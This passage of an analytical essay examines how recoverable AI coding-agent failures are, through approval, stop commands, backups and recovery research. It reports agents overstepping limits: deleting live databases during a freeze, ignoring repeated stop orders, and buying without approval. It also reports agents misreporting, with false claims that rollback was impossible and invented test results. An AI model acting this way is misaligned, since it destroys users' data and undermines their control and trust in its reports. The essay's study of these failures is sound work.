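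Anthropic's figures for agents that its customers built themselves are less detailed. About 73% of these agents' tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. The share fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise complex tasks less closely, even though it is harder to see what the agent is doing in them.

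If people were involved in the sample's 8,000 or so irreversible actions as often as in other actions, roughly 2,200 of them happened without human involvement. People may well guard irreversible actions more closely, which would make the number smaller, but Anthropic's averages don't show whether they do. Some customers may also have people check the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

Approval can also fail in less obvious ways. The prompt may be missing for the one action that needed it. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 on his card without asking him. The agent may also answer the prompt itself. Many older programs ask "are you sure?" before they delete something, assuming a person will read the question, but Docker points out that an agent can reply "y" within milliseconds.

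On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped on its own to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps only when the agent recognizes that it is uncertain, so it doesn't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong about which database it is connected to. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic has also built an automatic check, called Auto Mode, that decides which actions can go ahead without a prompt. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that it wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A person who approves everything out of habit would miss all of those cases. Anthropic says Auto Mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

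Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. This position seems right for edits under version control, but less so for payments and messages.

### Review before release

Before code written by an agent is released, another programmer can read it and automated tests can run on it. These checks catch mistakes in the code, but not what an agent does directly to a live system, as Kiro did.

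Review can also miss the same fault many times. The agent of Lovable, a service that builds applications from written descriptions, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the build or publishing process caught this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that more than 170 applications went out with the flaw and that one of them exposed 18,697 user records. This counts against the premise about reach, because one kind of error appeared in many separate projects at once. The exposure of records is also an external effect that no backup can reverse.

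Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity outages in a single week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One, on 5 March, lasted six hours, and shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon said at the time that "a software code deployment" was responsible (Fortune, 2026).

How much AI was to blame is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document that Amazon staff prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. In a note reported by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that Amazon had not yet fully established best practices and safeguards for using generative AI.

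Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the mistake affect more than it should have.

The deleted phrase is weak evidence on its own, since an editor could have cut it because it was a hasty mistake or because it was true but embarrassing. "GenAI-assisted changes" could also include changes an engineer made on bad advice from an AI. The main dispute is whether AI contributed to a pattern of outages or to a single one, and the public record doesn't resolve it.

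If Amazon's version is correct, a rule requiring extra review of AI-written code would have missed this error, because the AI tool only gave advice. The outage would also be a borderline agent incident, since the agent itself changed nothing. Quinn reads Amazon's defence as an admission that it had too few safeguards to keep one person's mistake from spreading. But Quinn also doubts that Amazon's outages were unusually frequent or severe, since every large company has bad weeks.

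The loss estimates are uncertain. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that an outage on 2 March, which showed shoppers the wrong delivery times, led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Docker gives an estimate of 6.3 million lost orders for the 5 March outage. But Docker sells a product to guard against this kind of failure, and it attributes both outages to AI-written code, which Amazon denies. Roytburg's report gives no count of lost orders.

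Even an accurate total for 5 March would measure agent failures only if an agent contributed to that outage, and Amazon doesn't identify the one outage that involved AI. Docker's account links Amazon's coding assistant, Q, to the 2 March outage. If AI was involved in that one, the loss connected with it was closer to 120,000 orders than 6.3 million. That is still a large loss from one piece of bad advice, but it fits the optimistic view that damage stays within one company and ends within hours.

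### The stop command

A stop command limits how long an error continues. It works when an agent errs slowly and visibly, as when a programmer corrects it mid-session. Someone must be watching and have time to react, and the command must actually halt the program.

People often have little time to stop an agent's error. Nobody at PocketOS could have reacted within nine seconds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 60 cases in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and in 54 of them the agent had taken the lead.

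People find it harder to keep paying attention when an agent works for longer. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which most people can sit through. But Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The starkest example of fading attention in the collection by Wang, Zhu and colleagues is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. On his fatal trip, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged, despite repeated warnings. People who supervise agents can form the same habit, although Autopilot is not an agent that runs commands.

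In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, could not stop her agent even though she was watching it. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to her posts, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

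Her real inbox was much bigger and overfilled the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. OpenClaw made room by compaction, which compresses earlier material, and lost her instruction not to act in the process. It then began deleting mail in bulk.

Yue told the agent to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on. She then ran to the computer it was running on and stopped it by killing its processes. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. "Irreversibly" may be too strong, because the screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows the agent preparing to "trash" old mail, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails.

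Her later messages probably failed for much the same reason as her original instruction: both were text for the model to read and could not physically prevent the next command. Killing the processes did not need the model's cooperation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that people who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside the conversation, through a second device or an administrator. A dependable stop button therefore has to act on the harness and be reachable from wherever the person is.

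Stopping an agent also does not undo the actions it has already taken. A fault-management bot at an Australian telecommunications firm repeatedly sent out field technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Halting the bot could prevent further dispatches, but it could not recover the cost of the trips already made.

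## Which deleted data came back

A deleted database, unlike a technician's wasted trip, can be fully restored if someone has a good copy. The claim that agent failures are recoverable therefore depends on what happened in the days after each deletion, which reporters have usually covered less closely than the deletion itself. Eight cases from 2025 and 2026 are prominent enough to compare, though one probably involved no agent and the outcome of two is unclear.

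### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tried out Replit's coding agent and posted about it as he went. The agent deleted a database during a freeze he had imposed. Fortune reported that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told him that it had destroyed months of work in seconds and that a rollback would not work.

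The rollback did work, and Lemkin got the data back. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or did not know the recovery options. According to Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, rollback covers database changes as well as edits to the program. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and that restoring a project took one click. So the records were probably never in much danger, but Lemkin believed the agent, which presumably caused part of the disruption. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Neither account gives the length of the disruption.

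The case is weaker evidence for the optimist than it looks. The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for what it calls a quickly built pet project. A rollback also discards any newer data, which matters far more when customers are placing orders than when one person is trying out a tool. The recovery may also have been partly luck. The guide describes rollback as a feature of the development environment, and Lemkin's live site shared its database with the development version. That shared database exposed the live records to the agent, but it may also have allowed the rollback to restore them.

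### PocketOS

PocketOS had more at stake, because car-rental companies use its software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its agent ran into a credential problem in the staging system and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk rented from the hosting company Railway. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the live database and its backups. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

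The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes posts by the founder, Jer Crane, saying that the rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car. Crane spent a whole day helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and he also contacted a lawyer.

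Railway then recovered the data. Computing reports that this took two days, during which PocketOS worked from the old backup, so the 30 hours may cover only the time when the service was completely down. Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data and that it keeps its own "disaster backups" in addition to the backups users set up. Nobody has reported that any of the deleted records stayed lost.

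Restoring the data could not undo the disruption. The rental companies had already done their emergency work by hand, and some of their customers had waited at a counter while staff looked for a booking. The restored copy also could not include bookings made after the deletion, so somebody presumably had to add those.

### The other cases

The third business database belonged to DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published under the name alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a different website on AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

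Terraform keeps a file that lists what it has built. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then copied the old file across for comparison. Without his noticing, the agent replaced the current file with the old one and told Terraform to destroy everything listed in it, which was the real course platform. The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic snapshots, which are saved copies of the database.

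Grigorev upgraded to a paid support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff confirmed that his request had deleted the database and every snapshot, but they also found a snapshot that he could not see in his account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that everything came back and mentions no gap in the data. However, his nightly snapshot ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so if AWS restored that day's snapshot, up to 21 hours of submissions would have been missing.

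The recovery in July 2026 was less complete. Antipov (2026) recounts in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") how an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the database of a developer's personal website. The agent had specified the live database as a "shadow database", a scratch copy that the developer's database tool clears before each use. This affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

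In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. That post is the only source for the story, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says it has since been deleted. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But the folder of copies contained 614 pointers to the original folders. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted what they led to.

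The developer used Git, a version-control program, but its history was on the same computer and the agent deleted that too. Git could still list thousands of file names but did not have the files' contents. It is unclear whether he ever recovered them. The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and according to a bot's summary, most people blamed him for neglecting basic practice.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus when an agent running Claude deleted them instead of renumbering pages. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. It is unclear how much data the owner recovered from the drive partition that Google's Antigravity agent deleted while clearing a project's cache.

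The only certain large loss is a television series, and an agent probably did not cause it. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Nobody could restore the hundreds of days of lost work, according to Örn's summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

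*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. TV4's finding contradicts Aftonbladet's sources, and there is little public evidence for either account, though TV4 had a reason to find out what happened to its own programme.

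| Case | What was deleted | Disruption | What brought it back | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records of over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Length unclear | Replit's rollback feature | Nothing reported |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 2.5 years of course data and its snapshots | About 24 hours | A snapshot that only AWS staff could see | Nothing reported |
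| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database and its volume backups | 30-hour outage; two days until the data returned | Railway's own disaster backups | No records reported; customers' time |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 22 tables of a personal website | Unplanned rebuild | The developer's backups and other sources | Part of the content |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 files and the local version history | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
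| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (human error, according to TV4) | A finished season | Premiere postponed into 2027 | Raw footage, which editors must cut again | The finished edit |
| William Baude, November 2026 | A year of lecture notes and a syllabus | Length unclear | Dropbox | Nothing reported |
| Google's Antigravity | A drive partition | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Of the seven deletions by agents, four ended with the data apparently restored in full and one with most of it restored. The other two are unresolved. This record supports the premise that agent failures are recoverable well, and it is better than most people would guess from the headlines.

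### Reports of loss that nobody updated

Several of these losses were first reported as permanent. Lemkin announced that Replit had deleted his entire database before he learned he could restore it. Crane wrote that PocketOS was rebuilding what it could, and Live Science later added Railway's statement to its article. Not every record of these incidents includes the corrections.

The OECD entry on DataTalks.Club says that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data, but not that he recovered it a day later. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" but also omits that the data was restored. Both entries are labeled "AI generated", and the PocketOS entry lists a maker of car-rental software under real estate, so it seems unlikely that anyone has checked them closely.

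Headlines have the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reported that 2.5 years of records "were nuked in an instant", and mentioned a happy ending of sorts only in the line underneath. In October 2026, six months after Railway restored the PocketOS data, Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (2026) described what was evidently the same case as an agent wiping out a person's company by deleting the code that ran it. The agent had deleted a database, not code, and the company had its data back within days.

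In the same article, a doubtful cause remains after a correction. The subheading gives TV4's explanation, which is human error and a failed backup, but the text below still describes an AI agent deleting the season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the deletion to an agent in the headline and reports TV4's contrary finding in the second paragraph. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) handled the claim better by treating it as disputed on the day it appeared.

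These mistakes mostly make agents look worse than they were, which supports the optimists' case. A catalogue built from early news reports will count restored databases as lost, so we can't assume that all 32 cases of data loss in the catalogue by Wang, Alam and colleagues were permanent. But we also can't assume that data was recovered when a report doesn't say. The developer with the 48,218 files may have recovered all of them or none.

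### Whether the error or the copy decided the outcome

Replit's agent ignored a freeze, the PocketOS agent guessed, and Grigorev's agent relied on a file that described the wrong system. The data came back in all three cases because a copy survived the deletion. The television edit was lost because its backup had failed, and the mistake in that case was apparently a person's. On this evidence, recovery depended much more on whether a copy survived than on the kind of mistake.

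This is partly true by definition, since nobody can restore data without a copy or the means to recreate it. All eight cases were also sudden deletions that somebody noticed quickly, while good copies were still available. Recovery would be harder if an agent quietly changed one price in fifty, and none of the eight cases involved an error like that.

Other people on Railway's customer forum had made much the same mistake as the PocketOS agent. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after mistakenly deleting the one of two volumes that held the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent, but the command was the same one the PocketOS agent used.

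A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through Railway's website, the employee explained, but the command bypassed that safeguard. The next day, in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026), Railway's support bot told a user who had overwritten three months of data that Railway had no snapshots of its own beyond the backups that customers set up. Less than two weeks later, Railway restored PocketOS's data from copies that it kept itself.

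Railway may have started making those copies in between, or they may not have covered every customer. The copies may also have existed all along, without the people and software answering support requests having any information about them. If so, antjanlaban's data may have been recoverable when the employee called the deletion permanent. The thread shows no recovery, though help may have come outside it.

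In the PocketOS case, Crane wrote that he had alerted Railway's chief executive publicly on X within ten minutes, and his account of the deletion then spread widely. No one has shown that this publicity is why Railway found a copy, but a customer with a small audience would have reason to wonder whether Railway would have recovered their data too.

In May another customer, docrocket-mad, asked Railway for the same kind of recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. This time a command had emptied the database but left the volume intact. The lost data included the bookings, customer lists and financial records of a children's science education business. The customer doesn't mention an agent either, and cites Railway's own article on PocketOS, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, as evidence that Railway keeps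 disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own.

According to the accepted reply, those backups protect against the deletion of a volume but not against a command run inside a working database. The customer had saved a copy of the damaged database's files and was still trying to reconstruct the records from the database's log of changes when the thread closed. The customer also complained that the PocketOS article had made Railway's protection seem broader than it is.

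The kind of error matters because it determines which copies are useful. PocketOS's own backups should have been enough to undo a deletion inside the database, but they were lost when the volume was deleted. Railway's disaster backups covered the deletion of a volume, but apparently would not have covered a deletion inside it. The developer with 48,218 missing files had a version history that would have undone a bad edit, but it was on the same computer as the files. Recovery depends on whether there is a copy that the particular mistake could not affect, and whether somebody with access to it is willing to look.

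### How much of it was luck

Five of the seven agent deletions ended in full or partial recovery. In three of them, the person who lost the data had a way to restore it. The developer of the personal website had backups, Baude had Dropbox, and Lemkin had a documented feature that he could have used immediately if he had not believed the agent.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were in a worse position because both depended on a copy that the customer could not see and had no apparent reason to expect. Grigorev paid an extra 10% for the promise of a faster reply, which did not guarantee that a copy existed. While he waited, he began planning how to continue the current course without its records. He writes that the loss would have been permanent for the older courses.

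Five cases are too few to give a rate. It is still uncomfortable that recovery depended on the hosting company in the two cases where an established service with many users had lost its data. The three recoveries that the victims controlled were of a trial project, a personal website and one professor's teaching notes.

An optimist can reply that the PocketOS recovery was not really luck, because some hosting companies keep spare copies in case customers delete things by mistake. From Railway's side, the disaster backups worked as intended. That is a fair point, and more deleted data may be recoverable than customers realise. But antjanlaban and docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same kind of help and did not get it, so a customer would be unwise to count on it.

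These cases also can't show how often deleted data comes back in general. Someone who restores a folder in five minutes has little reason to post about it, so recovery looks rarer than it is. But a founder whose complaint goes viral may get help that an unknown customer wouldn't, which has the opposite effect. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

The harm from having no usable copy is clearer. Grigorev waited about a day to get data back, and PocketOS about two. *The Challenge Sverige* had no working backup of its edit. The raw footage survived, but editors had to repeat work that had taken hundreds of days, and the premiere slipped by more than five weeks.

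## How recovery tools work and where they fail

Software teams have several tools that keep older copies of their work. Each protects against some mistakes but not others, so two teams that both say they have backups can lose very different amounts of work in the same accident.

### Copies of files

A Git commit records the current contents of the files a programmer chooses. Git can't restore what she wrote after her last commit, so an agent that overwrites a morning's uncommitted work may do more lasting harm than one that deletes a year of committed code.

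*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes further gaps in Git's protection. Git doesn't cover files outside the project, and programmers tell it to ignore some files inside, often the large or sensitive ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder within the project, so an agent that can edit the project can delete the history too. Uploading commits to a site such as GitHub protects them from this, but commits that haven't been uploaded can still be lost.

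Agent checkpoints save some of the states between commits. Claude Code saves the code before each user prompt. The user can then pick an earlier prompt from a menu and restore the code, the conversation or both. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's saved files about 30 days after the last save.

Anthropic lists several kinds of change that restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo. The most important are changes made with shell commands, which are typed instructions for running programs and moving or deleting files. Checkpoints track only the edits an agent makes with the harness's own editing tools. According to Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code's built-in tools can read, write and search files but not delete them. An agent therefore normally deletes files through the shell, where checkpoints offer little protection.

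Checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents (helpers the main agent starts) and skip files that are links to another location. In its notes for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic says that rewinding does not undo creating, moving or deleting folders, or any change to files on another machine. It tells Claude Code users to keep using Git for permanent history.

### Copies of a database

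A volume snapshot records a whole virtual disk at one moment. Railway's *Backups* explains that customers can schedule daily, weekly or monthly snapshots, which Railway keeps for 6, 27 or 89 days respectively. To restore a snapshot, Railway builds a new volume from it and connects that volume in place of the old one, which Railway keeps. The restored database lacks any data entered after the snapshot. Snapshots are also lost if their volume is lost, as PocketOS found.

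Point-in-time recovery can restore most changes made between snapshots. The database program PostgreSQL writes every change to a log, mainly so that the database can return to a consistent state after a crash, as PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains. A hosting company can save this log along with occasional full copies of the database. It can then undo a deletion made at 12:00 by loading the last full copy and replaying the logged changes up to 11:59.

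The hosting company has to start saving the log before the accident. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* tells customers to turn on log saving themselves, and they can then go back roughly four weeks. Replit turns it on for every new production database and keeps seven days of history by default, though customers can choose as little as six hours or switch it off.

Railway and Replit restore data differently. Railway builds a second database beside the live one, so the customer can inspect it and copy back only the missing rows. Replit replaces the live data, and the customer can then restore to an earlier time but not a later one, so a mistyped time could cause a second loss. Replit also warns that its checkpoint rollback, the feature that recovered Jason Lemkin's records in 2025, does not affect production databases. A customer who separates live data from test data, as engineers recommend,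 therefore needs point-in-time recovery as well.

An off-site backup is an export of the database that the customer stores somewhere else. Railway says it is the only kind of copy under the customer's control that survives the deletion of a volume or a whole project. It is only as recent as the last export, which in Railway's example runs once a day.

An "off-site" copy can also be in the same account as the original data. Railway's example puts the exports in storage that the customer creates within the same project, so an agent with a password for the whole account might be able to delete both the exports and the original data. Railway's guide also allows storage outside Railway, which that password would not open.

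Delayed deletion postpones the damage without making an extra copy. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that Railway schedules the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently destroys the data. This protects customers who never set up a backup, provided that somebody reads the email in time.

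The delay covers only the routes that the engineers remembered to include. After the PocketOS deletion bypassed it, Railway extended the delay to commands that programs send directly and to deleting backups, Abdelwahab writes. In May, it still did not cover wiping a volume. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a volume that held all of a service's live data, and learned from the reply that the 48 hours apply to a deleted volume but not to a wiped one.

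### When the last good copy is six hours old

Railway advises customers to practise restoring a backup, because an untested copy may not work. It also tells them to record the copy's age and how long the restoration took, which largely determine how much data is lost in an accident and how long recovery takes.

Suppose the bookshop takes 20 orders an hour and copies its database every twelve hours, most recently at 06:00.

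| Time | What happens | The cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The shop copies its database | None |
| 12:00 | An agent deletes the orders | The copy lacks 120 orders |
| 12:20 | A customer reports a broken page | The shop has also missed about 7 new orders |
| 13:00 | The programmer finishes restoring the copy | The shop has missed about 20 new orders and still lacks the 120 |
| 19:00 | She finishes retyping the 120 orders, at three minutes each | An hour of trade and six hours of work |

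A faster phone call would have saved some of the 20 missed orders but none of the 120. With point-in-time recovery, the programmer could have restored the database to 11:59 and lost perhaps one order, but the shop would still have been closed for an hour.

The 120 orders are recoverable only because the payment company has its own records of them. If the database had held essays that students typed directly into a website, there might have been no other copy to retype them from. Even with such records, a shop with 10,000 orders an hour would have 60,000 to retype after the same six hours, which would take one person 3,000 hours at three minutes each.

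A less visible mistake can make the latest copy useless. If the agent had corrupted some prices at 05:00, the last good copy would be from 18:00 the previous evening. Restoring it at noon would fix the prices but discard 18 hours of orders, most of them correct. Railway then recommends restoring an earlier state beside the live database and copying back only the damaged rows. Somebody must first work out which rows were damaged and when.

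### File damage in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers sorted them into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They read 100 reports to define their labels, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

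In the 207 incidents and attacks examined, 31% of the cases with a clearly reported outcome were easy to recover from, for example with a single Git command. Another 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring a backup. The remaining 40% could not be fully recovered, with a total loss in 23% and a partial loss in 17%.

These results are much worse than those of the prominent deletions of 2025 and 2026, where most of the data was recovered. Uncommitted work was probably a common kind of partial loss, and hosting companies have no spare copy of it. The 40% also seems to include some leaked passwords, which nobody can usefully recover. The 207 cases include demonstrated attacks as well as accidents, so the share for accidents alone could be higher or lower. The sample is also biased towards serious damage, as public complaints usually are.

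The damage reached outside the project in 42% of the cases: system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14%, and secrets such as passwords in 13%. This weakens the premise that damage stays within one project, although most of it presumably stayed on one person's computer. It also limits how much Git can recover, because Git covers only the project. In one case an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the shell's abbreviation for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead.

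Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, noticed later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. Security researchers reported the cases where users remained unaware, most of which involved agents silently sending passwords to attackers. These figures support the premise that someone notices soon, but they probably overstate how often this happens, because users don't report missing files they never notice, and researchers are unlikely to report them either.

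Agents were unreliable at warning of harm. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% they recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% they gave false accounts, such as invented test results or recovery steps that did not exist.

### A filesystem that waits for approval

Zhong and colleagues argue that the filesystem, the part of the computer that stores and retrieves files, should record what an agent did. The filesystem handles every file change, whichever command caused it, so it can also undo deletions made through the shell. They built such a filesystem for Linux called YoloFS, named after "YOLO mode", slang for running an agent without approval prompts.

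YoloFS sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and shows it to the agent as if the change had taken effect. The real file stays as it was. At the end of the session the user sees a list of everything the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes to the real files or throws them away. The agent can't commit them itself.

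YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a command did something unexpected, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another way. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses an attempt to read a file such as a private login key until the user allows or refuses it.

Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code style checker also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the 11 tasks, and in the other it inspected the program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

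In the other three tasks, the agent saw the damage and accepted it. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of publishing the project. The real files were still safe because YoloFS was holding the changes for review, but the user would have had to spot the problem in the list of changes. The test did not measure how often users would do so. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice, but a real session might end with hundreds of changes to review.

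A second test checked whether this protection interferes with normal work. Of 112 routine tasks, such as copying or searching files, Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to respond 0.4 times per task on average, down from 0.9. Ordinary reading and writing were about as fast as on a standard Linux filesystem.

These are good results for a problem that much existing protection misses, but they come from the system's own designers and cover only files on one computer. YoloFS could not have held back the PocketOS agent's command, because that command deleted a database on another company's machines.

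### Recovery tools in 50 systems

Tools that work in a test may still fail their users. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public evidence on recovery in 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 programs that keep agents running over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. The search covered eight kinds of recovery mechanism and ended on 9 November 2026. Two AI models graded the evidence separately, other agents settled their disagreements, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

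The search found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in real work. The mechanism fully recovered the run in 19 of them, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

Rollback fully recovered the run in only one of 15 reports. In one failure, a user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost uncommitted work of their own. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that reverting a session undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. Both commands worked as designed, but they undid different changes from the ones the users expected.

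Resuming from a checkpoint did no better, with one full recovery in 27 reports. Users typically had to remove leftover lock files by hand before a session would restart, or found that it had restarted without their settings. These failures may be less serious, since users often lose time and not data when a session won't resume. Logs of the agent's actions had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. People used the logs to work out what had gone wrong and repair it, though a log doesn't restore anything by itself.

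Hapuarachchi warns that these numbers are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, and people file issues when something breaks.

The study's counts also can't be read as rates of how often recovery tools work or fail, because of how it tallies outcomes. The numbers of systems with real-use evidence for each mechanism add up to exactly 128, so the study appears to record one outcome for each combination of system and mechanism. If so, an undo command that worked a million times and failed in one well-documented case could count as a single failure. The study does show that these tools fail in real use, often by restoring less than the user expected, and that public evidence of full recoveries is scarce.

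### Effects that nobody can roll back

All of these tools restore data that the user or a hosting company controls. They do not undo external effects because, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) puts it, the agent does not own the system it has changed. For example, a payment is in the bank's records and a sent email is in the recipient's inbox.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make matters worse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) notes that a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not reverse an email or a booking. If an agent books a hotel and the user then rewinds it to a point before the booking, the agent has no record of the booking and may make a second one.

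An error message can mislead in the same way. If the connection drops just after an agent sends a payment, the agent gets an error even though the bank may have paid, and trying again could pay the bill twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes the general point that such an error doesn't prove that nothing happened. Some payment services prevent double payments by accepting a unique code with each request and ignoring repeats of the same code, but an agent can't add that protection to a service that lacks it.

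When an external effect has already happened, the usual remedy is compensation, which means taking a second action to offset the first. Database researchers worked out the main idea in 1987 under the name "saga". They split a long job into steps and paired each step with an offsetting action. If a step fails, the program runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) adapted this for agents in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. Their program logs every tool call and looks up the matching undo action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a call fails, the program first retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it undoes each completed step in the log, starting with the most recent. Ordinary code does the undoing, so it doesn't depend on the model keeping track of its own steps.

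The tests of RAC used three simulated problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. RAC handled 8 of 9 runs correctly. The same kind of agent without RAC handled none, or 3 when recovery instructions were added to its prompt. In the hardest problem, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the system always rejected the third booking, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with a fast, inexpensive model, but in none of three with GPT-5.4. There were too few runs to rank the methods precisely, but the results suggest that a stronger model doesn't remove the problem.

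RAC also has a serious gap. If it finds no undo action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as displaying text, have no undo either. But under this rule, RAC would treat a sent email as if it had changed nothing.

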